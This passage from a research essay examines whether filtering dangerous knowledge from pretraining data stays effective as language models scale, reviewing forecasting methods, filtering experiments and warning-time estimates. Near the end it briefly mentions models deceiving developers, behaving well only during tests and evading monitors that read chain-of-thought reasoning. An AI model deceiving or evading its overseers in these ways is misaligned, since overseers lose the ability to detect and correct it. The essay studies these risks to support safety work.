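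The first and third curves are harder to tell apart. At $10^{21}$ operations they would produce about 75 and 66 successes in 10,000 attempts, a difference that chance could explain. Yet one curve reaches 50% success with a thousandth as many operations as the other. More measurements would establish the slope where success rates are near zero, but the forecaster still has to assume a formula for higher rates, and that assumption can affect the forecast more than the data do.

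The 2% is also uncertain. If it comes from 4 successes in 200 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. Even with a slope known to be exactly 1, the 50% point could then be anywhere from about $10^{24.9}$ to $10^{27.2}$.

### Counting one success in 100,000

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addressed the measurement problem with a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until $r$ of them are correct, with $r$ usually 1 or 2. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, PassUntil could detect success rates of about 0.001%.

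They trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a model with 2.4 billion. Because the larger model also trained on more text, the extrapolation ratio is about 2.5. They used the same law as in the coding forecast for GPT-4, with model size in place of compute. In one version, they fitted a single curve to the average score. In the other, they fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the predictions, using the loss on the correct answer to help with questions that small models almost never solved.

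| Task | Actual score | One curve for all questions | A curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, models trained on code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, models trained on code and text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the second method missed by only 0.05% of the actual score, the best of the four results. On the film task, the same method's forecast was 19% too high, and the simpler method came closer. All four forecasts would still have been useful to a laboratory, because the film and date scores might have been zero on a conventional test.

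Success rates rose very differently from question to question. On one easy HumanEval problem, the rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the next three succeeded 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time. A filtered fact corresponds to a single question, so its forecast would be based on a few numbers like these.

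Hu and colleagues' mathematics is partly reassuring about inferences that take several steps. If a model recalls each of five facts with probability $p$, and $-\log p = A/C^{\alpha}$, then the probability of recalling all five follows the same law with $5A$ in place of $A$. When some steps improve more slowly than others, they prove that growth falls behind the law, because the slowest-improving step increasingly limits the whole inference. A forecast that extends the early trend would then overestimate the ability, which is the more cautious error.

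However, on five of eight tasks that asked models to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, success grew faster than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They could fit a curve to it afterwards but did not predict it. They tentatively suggest that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task, and that one of them, useless in small models, outperforms the others as models grow.

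The same could happen if a filter leaves more than one route to a fact. Suppose one route succeeds 0.7% of the time in a small model and 1.9% of the time in a model with ten times the compute, while a second route almost never succeeds in the small model and succeeds 0.2% of the time in the larger one. If both routes follow the law, increasing the small model's compute a thousandfold would raise the first route's success rate to 8% and could raise the second's to 53%. A forecaster who fitted only the two models' overall success rates, 0.7% and 2.1%, would expect an overall rate of about 10%.

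### Using other companies' models

Most research groups cannot train a long series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families instead. These families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so plotting their scores against compute gives a blur. The researchers first reduced each model's results on standard benchmarks to three summary scores, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. They then assumed two relationships:

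$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad \log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} \approx \beta\cdot S_m + \gamma.$$

$S_m$ stands for the three summary scores of model $m$, and $p_m$ is its success rate on the new task. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into general ability. The weights $\beta$ and the constant $\gamma$ describe the task and are the same for every family.

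Ruan and colleagues fitted these relationships to the 47 models trained with no more than $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations and tested them on the 30 larger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Success rates followed smooth S-shaped curves, and results from the weaker models were often enough to predict where the steep part would fall. They also publicly registered their formulas before some of the test models existed. The forecasts held for Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was about 450 times the cut-off.

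That ratio overstates how far ahead the method can predict, because Ruan and colleagues forecast the large model's score from its results on other benchmarks, which aren't available until the model exists. Predictions from compute alone were much worse, probably because of differences between model families. A developer could estimate $S_m$ in advance by extending the trend within its own model family, but any error in that estimate would carry over into the forecast.

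On the two arithmetic tasks, so many models below the cut-off already had near-perfect scores that the forecast would have been trivial, so the researchers lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its usual value.

The method is more convincing as a way to find which abilities improve together. It predicted GPT-4's results on agent benchmarks using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, and the prediction depended heavily on programming ability. If implicit inference improves with some ordinary benchmark in the same way, that benchmark could be an early sign of it.

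### Bringing the ability forward by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the hardest case, in which every available model scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, meaning those with a higher pretraining loss, and that more fine-tuning data increases this shift. They measured the shift for several amounts of data and used it to estimate the pretraining loss at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

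They described the score with a bent line that stays flat until the loss $L$ falls to a threshold $E$ and then rises:

$$\text{score} = a\,\max(E-L,\,0) + b.$$

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, $D$:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c.$$

To forecast the ordinary model, they set $D$ to the handful of examples in a normal prompt. They fitted the curves to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecast against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, which do acquire the abilities.

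When the researchers used all the 3-billion-parameter copies, the predicted thresholds were close to the real ones on all four tests. They then removed the strongest copies one by one to see how early the forecast would have worked.

| Test | Extrapolation ratio |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

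The number makes the mathematics result look a little more solid than it is. One forecast narrowly failed, although the forecasts on either side of it succeeded, and three of the copies had technically already passed the threshold, with scores below 3%.

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if its predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. For Llama 2, they estimated that a 0.15 drop in loss corresponds to an increase from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. An error of 0.1 can therefore amount to a large part of a fourfold lead. Most of the errors were smaller, but a fourfold lead still doesn't tell a laboratory precisely when an ability will appear.

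They also made a real forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which all the Llama 2 models scored below 0.2%. They predicted that a Llama 2 model with about 325 billion parameters would begin to solve them, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never trained such a model on the same data, so nobody can check the prediction.

### Long forecasts need early successes

The ratios in these experiments depend mostly on what the smaller models could already do.

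| Forecast | Extrapolation ratio | Evidence from weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on coding problems | At least 1,000 | Every model had solved each problem at least once |
| Llama 3 on ARC Challenge | 3,800 for loss, 50 for the score | Llama 2 models helped to fix the score curve |
| Ruan and colleagues | About 450 | Many models, some only slightly above chance, plus the large model's other scores |
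| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 | Scores at least 5 points above chance |
| Snell and colleagues | 1.9 to 4.3 | Scores near chance until fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | 2.5 | Successes as rare as one in 100,000 |

Some of the methods may work at larger ratios than researchers tested. Hu and colleagues, for example, had no model larger than 2.4 billion parameters to check their forecasts against. But the only forecasts that started from chance-level performance reached at most about four times ahead, even though the researchers chose tests on which they knew the ability would appear.

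### How often the trend does not hold

Published forecasts tend to concern tasks that scale well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, were too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

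The 39% is the share of tasks whose scores follow one simple type of curve, not the success rate of forecasting in general. Lourie and colleagues count a sudden rise as irregular even if an S-shaped curve would fit it. Some of the missing trends may also reflect the choice of models. For example, the reading test BoolQ showed no trend in one set of experiments, where the models covered only a narrow range of losses, but it did show a trend in another set with a wider range.

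Small changes of set-up altered the type of curve, which is more worrying for filtering. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one project and improved cleanly in the other, although the two shared some training data and differed in details such as the architecture and the number of answer options. Changing the text on which researchers measured loss could even reverse which of two training corpora seemed better. A laboratory comparing two filters would therefore have to measure loss on the same text for both, and ideally check that another text gives the same ranking.

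*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are especially hard to predict. The study tracked individual questions from 12 benchmarks across five model families. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the wrong options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Accuracy, which records only whether the correct option came first, correlated with compute even more weakly.

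Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 40% gets the question right if three wrong answers have 20% each, but gets it wrong if one of them has the whole remaining 60%. As models grow, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together, but the amount on the incorrect ones varies widely from question to question.

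Meta nevertheless forecast Llama 3's score on this benchmark very accurately. The results are compatible because Meta predicted an average over many questions, while Schaeffer and colleagues studied questions one at a time. They argue, however, that the fluctuations don't fully cancel out in an average. Predicting whether a model can infer a single filtered fact is harder for a laboratory because there are no other questions to average over.

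This complicates forecasts based on the gap between the log-probabilities of the filtered fact and a plausible wrong answer. The gap shows whether the model gives the fact a higher probability than the wrong answer, but it probably follows a less regular trend than either log-probability alone. A forecaster could extend the trend for each candidate answer separately and find where the correct one becomes the most probable. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting trends to the wrong options in this way, but leave open whether it would work.

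### Curves with a bend in them

If a simple curve cannot describe a sudden rise, one with a bend might. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly together. With one bend, their formula is

$$y = a + b\,C^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{C}{d}\right)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f}.$$

Here $y$ is the score or error, $a$ is its limit, $b$ sets its overall level, and $c_0$ is the slope before the bend. The bend comes at compute $d$, $f$ sets how gradual the bend is, and $c_1$ is the change in slope. The formula can describe performance that stays flat and then rises, or that gets worse before it improves.

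The bent curve extrapolated better than four simpler formulas on 69% of image-recognition tasks and 75% of language tasks. In one image experiment, it predicted performance accurately at more than ten times the largest scale used in the fit. Krajewski and colleagues found no such advantage on their 12 benchmarks. The bent curve was better on six and their simpler law on the other six, and the average error was 2.5 points for the bent curve and 2.0 for the simpler law.

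The formula cannot reveal a bend that lies well beyond the data. When $C$ is much smaller than $d$, the term in brackets is almost 1, so $d$, $f$ and $c_1$ have no visible effect on the scores. If every score so far is zero, the data fit a bend at ten times the compute as well as a bend at a million times, or no bend at all. Caballero and colleagues generally fitted data from around a bend before predicting what came after it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats such forecasts as inherently uncertain and criticises methods that return a single best curve. A range of possible curves would be far more useful for a safety decision.

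### Newer methods

In 2026 researchers have mostly tried to use more of the information that training produces. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, and it also worked on model families it had not been trained on. Losses on individual tokens should be useful for a fact filtered from the training data, because such a fact affects very few tokens. But the network is trained on results from familiar benchmarks, and it has little to extrapolate from while a model's scores are still zero.

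*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses copies of a model saved early in a training run to predict its accuracy later in the same run. It measures copies from the first 80,000 steps with metrics that are smoother than accuracy and chosen for each task, then predicts accuracy at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times the compute. A laboratory could use such a forecast to stop a run early, but the warning would come later than one from a series of smaller models, because the large model would already be in training.

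*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance developers can reach with a given amount of compute, rather than the average. That is closer to what a safety team needs, because post-training can raise a model's score considerably without more pretraining. A filter that works for a typical model may therefore fail for one that has been carefully post-trained.

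### Which methods could forecast implicit inference?

None of these studies applied its method to a hidden fact that a model had to infer from its training data. The closest is the parameter law for knowledge graphs, which predicted the best model size for one real graph but not the success rate of a larger model. The experiments with fictitious chatbots covered four sizes of GPT-3, too few to both fit a curve and test it.

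Repeated sampling would be the easiest method to transfer. A laboratory could remove a harmless fact from its corpus, leave the indirect evidence, train a series of small models, and ask each one for the fact up to 100,000 times. In the chatbot experiments, two models scored 0% at giving calling codes before the next one scored 40%. Sampling on this scale could show whether the models that scored 0% would succeed once in a hundred attempts or once in a hundred thousand. Those two rates would lead to very different forecasts.

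The question would need an open answer that a model is unlikely to guess. PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice questions, and the library's closing day would be unsuitable because there are only seven possible answers. Hu and colleagues also had to drop film titles that were common words, because even small models produced them by accident. For a filtered fact, the best control would be a second series of models trained without the indirect evidence. Any success in those models would come from guessing or from documents that the filter missed.

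The two-step method could use the same models. Its first curve would track the loss on the filtered fact itself, and its second would link that loss to the success rate. To fit the second curve, the laboratory needs at least a few models that sometimes succeed, so it should include several harmless facts that range from easy to very hard. It would fit the curve to the easy facts and have to assume that the hard ones follow the same curve. In *Connecting the Dots*, the same model could define $x-1$ but not $x+5$, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

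Fine-tuning is the only one of these methods that researchers have tested on abilities that start at chance level, but it is hard to apply here because training a model on the filtered fact would teach it the answer. The laboratory would have to fine-tune the model on other inferences of the same kind, with known answers, and see whether it then recovers the missing fact. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up the growth of an ability or only brings out one that is already there, and they warn that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

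Their method may be more useful for comparing filters. They correctly predicted which of two training corpora would make MMLU scores rise earlier, using only 3-billion-parameter models that had not yet improved on the test. A laboratory could use the same method to predict which of two filters would delay the recovery of a harmless test fact for longer. It would only need to predict which filter fails at lower compute, which is easier than predicting the compute at which either one fails.

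Testing observational scaling laws on inductive inference after fine-tuning would take little compute. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models could reproduce the main trends from their full set, so a university group could fine-tune a dozen public models on the distances to a hidden city and compare the results with ordinary benchmark scores. This would give the first proper curve of performance against model size for that task. It would be much weaker evidence about filtering before pretraining, since the pretraining data for all those models included text about the cities.

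## Does data filtering get weaker as models grow?

In experiments so far, filtering has become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered text fell further behind unfiltered ones as both grew. But their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters, which is probably too small to infer much that their training data does not state. The filtered models also seem to have kept improving on the filtered subject, though more slowly. A laboratory trying to keep a model from learning one dangerous fact needs to know how far that improvement will go.

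### How a filtered subject can return

A model can still get information about a filtered subject from documents the filter missed, later training or material in the prompt. Implicit inference is a fourth route, and the only one that does not require text stating the information.

Greater size could make each of these easier, because larger models generally learn more from a few examples and make better use of a prompt. Filters also miss more documents as training sets grow. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of the documents it is meant to find, though more than half of what it flags at that setting is harmless. If a corpus of a billion documents contains 10,000 dangerous ones, a filter that catches 98% leaves 200 of them. If the next model trains on ten times as much similar text, the same filter leaves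 2,000. A larger model may therefore recover a fact only because more of its training documents stated it.

### Filtering at 7 billion parameters

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design but differed in how strictly the researchers had filtered the data. The filtering classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training did.

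The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to biological threats. A model can beat guessing on it without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored around chance on that version. Filtering also lowered scores on the multiple-choice version, but circuit breaking, a method that developers apply after training to disrupt a model's processing of dangerous text, lowered them slightly more.

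O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

This durability is modest evidence against hidden inference. If the filtered models had inferred many of the missing facts but could not state them, a little extra training should have brought those facts out. That is roughly what happened when Berglund and colleagues rewarded a model for answering in German.

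The experiment's test measures factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the public test, so their models are weaker than the best of the same size. Because all the models are the same size, the study gives only one point on the curve $p(C)$, which is not enough to estimate its slope.

One failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests a problem with measuring inference this way. They used a language model to rewrite papers on the subject so that the content was wrong, then trained filtered models on the results. They hoped to make the models even more ignorant, but the models' scores often rose. The false documents are unlikely to have taught them the correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that biological-sounding text made the models better at exploiting clues in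 the questions. A larger filtered model could gain points in the same way from harmless biology, without inferring anything the filter had removed.

### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Filtering had a much weaker effect in Anthropic's experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons filtered out and one without filtering. At a "medium" size that the company does not specify, filtering cut the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. The researchers call this a 33% reduction because filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 percentage points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. Scores on general tests did not fall significantly.

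Two-thirds of the model's advantage over guessing therefore survived filtering, but there is little reason to think inference explains this. The unfiltered model scored well below the 46% that can be reached on the biology questions by always picking the longest answer, so it can't have learned much to begin with. Some of the questions probably also require ordinary chemistry and biology, which the researchers did not want to filter out.

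Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to what the trained model will know. A large model prompted with a definition of harmful content did best at sorting artificial test documents. But when they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the resulting filter slightly raised the dangerous score. They suggest this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

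### More effective compared with what?

Rathi and Radford trained models of many sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small cannot do anything dangerous, so the researchers filtered out medical knowledge instead of dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. They compared discarding whole documents with blanking out individual medical tokens and leaving the surrounding text. For the same loss in biology performance, filtering tokens made the models worse at medicine than filtering documents did.

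They expressed the effect of a filter as a slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute $C$ predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less compute $C'$, the slowdown is $C/C'$. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 when the filter removed documents and more than 7,000 when it removed tokens.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes because Rathi and Radford increased training data along with model size, so compute grew roughly as the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 20 million parameters. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000 figure probably comes from extending the curve and is less certain.

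The slowdown increased with model size under both kinds of filter. This is what "more effective with scale" means here, and it is compatible with a filtered model that keeps getting better at medicine. Leave aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, and suppose that the rest falls as $C^{-a}$ without filtering and as $C^{-b}$ with it, where $b$ is smaller than $a$. Then

$$C' \propto C^{\,b/a}, \qquad \frac{C}{C'} \propto C^{\,1-b/a}.$$

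If $b$ is positive, both quantities grow. The table uses invented numbers, with $b$ equal to half of $a$.

| Compute used to train the filtered model | Slowdown | Unfiltered model that does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 100 | $10^{18}$ |
| $10^{22}$ | 1,000 | $10^{19}$ |
| $10^{24}$ | 10,000 | $10^{20}$ |

With each step down the table, the filter becomes more effective by Rathi and Radford's measure, but the filtered model also gains medical ability. The slowdown is useful for choosing between a filtered and an unfiltered model of the same size, while the last column is useful for predicting when a filtered model will reach the danger level $p^{*}$. Rathi and Radford report that filtering made the exponents for medicine smaller, which suggests the filtered models were still improving.

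### Were the models too small to infer?

Larger models trained on more text, so they saw more medical tokens that the classifier had missed. The slowdown still grew with model size, so missed text did not overwhelm the filter in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters.

Rathi and Radford's result is much weaker evidence against the possibility that larger models will infer what a filter removed. Models as small as theirs have shown little inference of this kind without far more practice at combining facts than ordinary text provides, so theirs would probably have shown little whether or not larger models can do it.

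A few inferred facts would also be likely to go undetected, because the trend with size comes entirely from average loss on medical text, which they would barely change. The researchers tested question answering only on the 1.8-billion-parameter models, because smaller models, even unfiltered, were too weak to give useful results. With either kind of filter, these models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When answering freely, models trained with token filtering were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

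Another reason for caution is that removing all of medicine takes away most of the knowledge from which a model could infer any one medical fact, whereas a narrower filter would leave more of it. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states. The filtered models could still separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered one, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. They apparently had a general sense of what counts as medicine but few of its concepts.

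The study comes closest to testing inference when it compares two ways of filtering tokens. One let the model read medical words without training it to predict them, while the other replaced those words with a blank symbol. The researchers worried that a model could learn about medical words just from reading them in context, and they cite work on out-of-context reasoning. When they retrained the largest models on medicine, the ones that had seen only blanks needed about four times as much text to catch up. Reading the words probably taught the other models something, although the blanks may also have disrupted learning in other ways in the models that saw them.

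Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters. They argue that filtering would still be useful even if the trend reversed, because a model that doesn't know a subject has to reason about it at length in its chain of thought, which a monitor can read. This argument applies to a model that relearns the subject from a search tool, but not to implicit inference, in which the model writes out no reasoning.

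Scale also creates a problem for labelling. Rathi and Radford used models much stronger than the ones they were training to decide which text was medical. They note that such a gap gets harder to maintain as models grow. A laboratory training the world's strongest model has no stronger one to label its data. When the labels were otherwise good, even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. The laboratory could compensate by filtering more aggressively, but the model would lose some general ability.

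### Confining knowledge instead of removing it

Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, tried to reduce the harm from dangerous documents that filters miss. Their method reserves a small part of each layer for the dangerous subject. Training on documents labeled "dangerous" changes only the reserved part. For documents labeled "safe", the model runs with that part switched off. Documents with uncertain labels can change any part of the model. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero, which deletes what that part has learned.

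In the first test, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. With an ordinary filter, the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a few missed stories. With the new method, the unlabelled stories mostly changed the reserved part of the model, presumably because that part already handled Spanish. The share of Spanish that leaked into the rest of the model fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

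They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, the method removed more biology than filtering did, but it took about 6% more compute to reach that level. These models are very small, but the results are encouraging because missed documents are the route by which one would expect filtering to weaken as models grow.

If evidence is scattered across documents that each look harmless, any conclusion they jointly support would probably end up in the part of the model that the developer keeps. A description of a standard laboratory protocol, for example, would probably be labeled "safe", and the model would then learn from it with the reserved part switched off. An uncertain label might help if the text resembled the dangerous subject closely enough for the model to use the reserved part.

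Rathi and Radford suggest filtering each piece of text by its estimated influence on the dangerous ability instead of by its subject. In principle, this could catch evidence that looks harmless. But influence can only be estimated in a model that the evidence already affects. If only large models can combine the evidence, measuring influence in a small model would not show which text to remove.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro's score can show

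Moonshot's model is far larger than any of these, at 2.8 trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. By the scores Constantin reported, the filtered version kept about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking over the earlier Kimi K3.

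The filter's effect may be larger than it looks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts. The filtered version solved 81% of tasks, and the unfiltered version solved 90.5%. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would be about 42% and 54%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough, but they show how allowing repeated attempts can hide part of a filter's effect.

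Much of the remaining ability probably came from the original Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3". According to Maier, the company filtered the data in the later stages of training, which suggests that the new model retained whatever K3 had learned about security in its first and longest stage. The two versions therefore differ only in their later training.

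The later training can explain much of the rest. Moonshot used far more reinforcement learning for this model than for K3, and the filtered version kept all the general programming tasks. The test also gave the model a hint and the source code of the program it was attacking, and nothing in the accounts suggests that the model had to answer without reasoning. A skilled programmer with the same material could find many of the flaws without having read about hacking.

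The scores don't distinguish implicit inference from these explanations. They also don't show that filters weaken as models grow, because Moonshot reported the comparison at only one model size. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning exercises. Both are explicit sources, which the company could remove once it had found them. Maier nevertheless concludes that hacking ability "emerges from general training data".

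### Facts that follow from other facts

Hacking may be unusually hard to filter from training data. Whether a program contains a flaw follows from the program and the rules of the machine that runs it, and a model developer can't remove those from the data without removing programming. Facts in other subjects vary widely in how far they follow from the data left after filtering.

Suppose someone deletes every statement of the boiling point of pentane, a hydrocarbon with five carbon atoms, from a training corpus. The corpus still contains the boiling points of pentane's neighbours in the same chemical series.

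| Compound | Carbon atoms | Boiling point (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Propane | 3 | −42.1 |
| Butane | 4 | −0.5 |
| Pentane | 5 | deleted |
| Hexane | 6 | 68.7 |
| Heptane | 7 | 98.4 |

The average for butane and hexane is 34.1. A smooth curve through all four remaining points gives

$$\frac{42.1 + 4(-0.5) + 4(68.7) - 98.4}{6} \approx 36.1,$$

which is the true value to one decimal place. The deleted number was never really missing. By contrast, nothing about butane or hexane reveals the catalogue number that a particular supplier gives to pentane. If a developer deletes every mention of that number, no amount of chemistry will bring it back.

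Information theory makes the difference exact. Let $z$ be the hidden fact, $R$ the text that remains after filtering, and $W$ the weights of a model trained on that text. The mutual information $I$ between two things is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Since the model learns about $z$ only through $R$,

$$I(z;W) \le I(z;R).$$

Training can't create information about the fact that the text did not contain. If the remaining text narrows the fact down to $m$ equally likely candidates, then

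$$p(C) \le \frac{1}{m}$$

at every level of compute. For the supplier's number, $m$ might be in the millions, and a model a thousand times larger would do no better. For pentane's boiling point it is close to one, so the text sets almost no limit and everything depends on whether the model can find the pattern. This is where scale matters. A larger model can get closer to the limit but can't pass it.

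The limit offers less protection when answers are easy to check, because a user can test many guesses. If 1,000 equally likely candidates remain, 100 different guesses have a 10% chance of including the right one.

Dangerous knowledge usually includes some facts that a model could infer and some that it could not. WMDP-Bio includes questions about what a particular experiment found and questions about the general difficulties of a technique, and a filtered model is far more likely to work out the answers to the second kind. A procedure can combine steps that an expert could derive with settings that someone found by trial and error. A filter that reliably removed the settings might be enough to keep a model from giving the full procedure, even if the model could infer everything else. Biology has many such details, because evolution and laboratory accidents produce facts that nobody would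 predict.

Chen and colleagues propose filtering out AI research papers that describe how a model might deceive its developers, so that a model could not use these strategies through out-of-context reasoning. This might work for the details of a specific monitoring system, which are arbitrary and therefore hard to infer from other text. It seems much less promising for the general idea that a model might behave well during tests, since novels, history and game theory all contain close parallels.

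To estimate $m$ for a real fact, a developer would have to know what the rest of the corpus implies about it. The same difficulty prevents anyone from calculating how large a model must be to make a given inference. Sorting facts into rough groups is easier. A subject expert could identify which removed facts a colleague might have predicted, and the developer could treat the filter as least secure for those.

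### Models that have read only old texts

A cutoff date is a kind of filter. If a developer trains a model only on texts written before a certain year, the training data excludes all later discoveries, and nobody has to decide which documents are dangerous. Asking the model about those discoveries then tests whether it can infer what its training data lacks.

Mendeleev's predictions would make a good example. In 1871 he used the pattern in the properties of known elements to predict an undiscovered one below silicon, with an atomic weight of about 72. Chemists found germanium 15 years later, and its atomic weight is 72.6. A model trained on texts from before Mendeleev published his periodic table would have had much of the evidence he used. X-rays would make a poor example because Röntgen discovered them in 1895 when a screen in his laboratory glowed unexpectedly. A model's failure to predict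 them would only show that earlier texts did not contain the answer.

The test excludes the discovery from the training data more cleanly than any filter can, but only if the documents are dated correctly. A modern introduction to an old book, or a misdated later edition, could state the discovery outright. The question can also reveal too much. A model asked for the atomic weight of "the missing element below silicon" learns from the question that an element is missing and where it belongs, which was a large part of what Mendeleev worked out.

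Model size is the harder problem. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a historical corpus of 50 billion tokens would suit a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Training on the same text several times could support a somewhat larger model. Such models would be only slightly bigger than Rathi and Radford's, so a failure would again be weak evidence about the models that laboratories worry about.

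Researchers can test even the largest language models on results that appeared after their training cutoffs. But recent results often circulate in drafts and talks before official publication, so the training data may already contain them. The comparison would also need models of several sizes with the same cutoff and training method. The models would have to answer immediately, because one that reaches a new result after hours of written reasoning has shown that it can do research. That is a different reason to doubt a filter, and a monitor has some chance of detecting such reasoning.

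## How much warning could a laboratory have before filtering fails?

A laboratory might have about four to fifteen months of warning, depending on how fast its compute grows. The best method tested on abilities that start at chance level could forecast about four times ahead in compute. The estimate assumes that this method also works for implicit inference, which nobody has tried. To get a reliable forecast, a laboratory would first have to run an experiment with hidden facts it had planted itself.

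### From a ratio to months

Suppose the compute behind a laboratory's largest model grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and a forecast reaches $r$ times ahead. The warning in years is then

$$t = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}.$$

Developers also find ways to get a better model from the same amount of training compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, uses "effective compute" to cover both these improvements and growth in training compute. A model has $K$ times the effective compute of an earlier one if it performs as well as the earlier design would with $K$ times the training compute.

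A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which compute and efficiency both triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. The table also includes faster growth, again as an assumption.

| Yearly growth | Warning if $r = 1.9$ | Warning if $r = 4$ | Warning if $r = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (compute only) | 7 months | 15 months | 6.3 years |
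| 5× (compute only) | 5 months | 10 months | 4.3 years |
| 9× (3× compute, 3× efficiency) | 3.5 months | 7.6 months | 3.1 years |
| 15× (5× compute, 3× efficiency) | 3 months | 6 months | 2.6 years |
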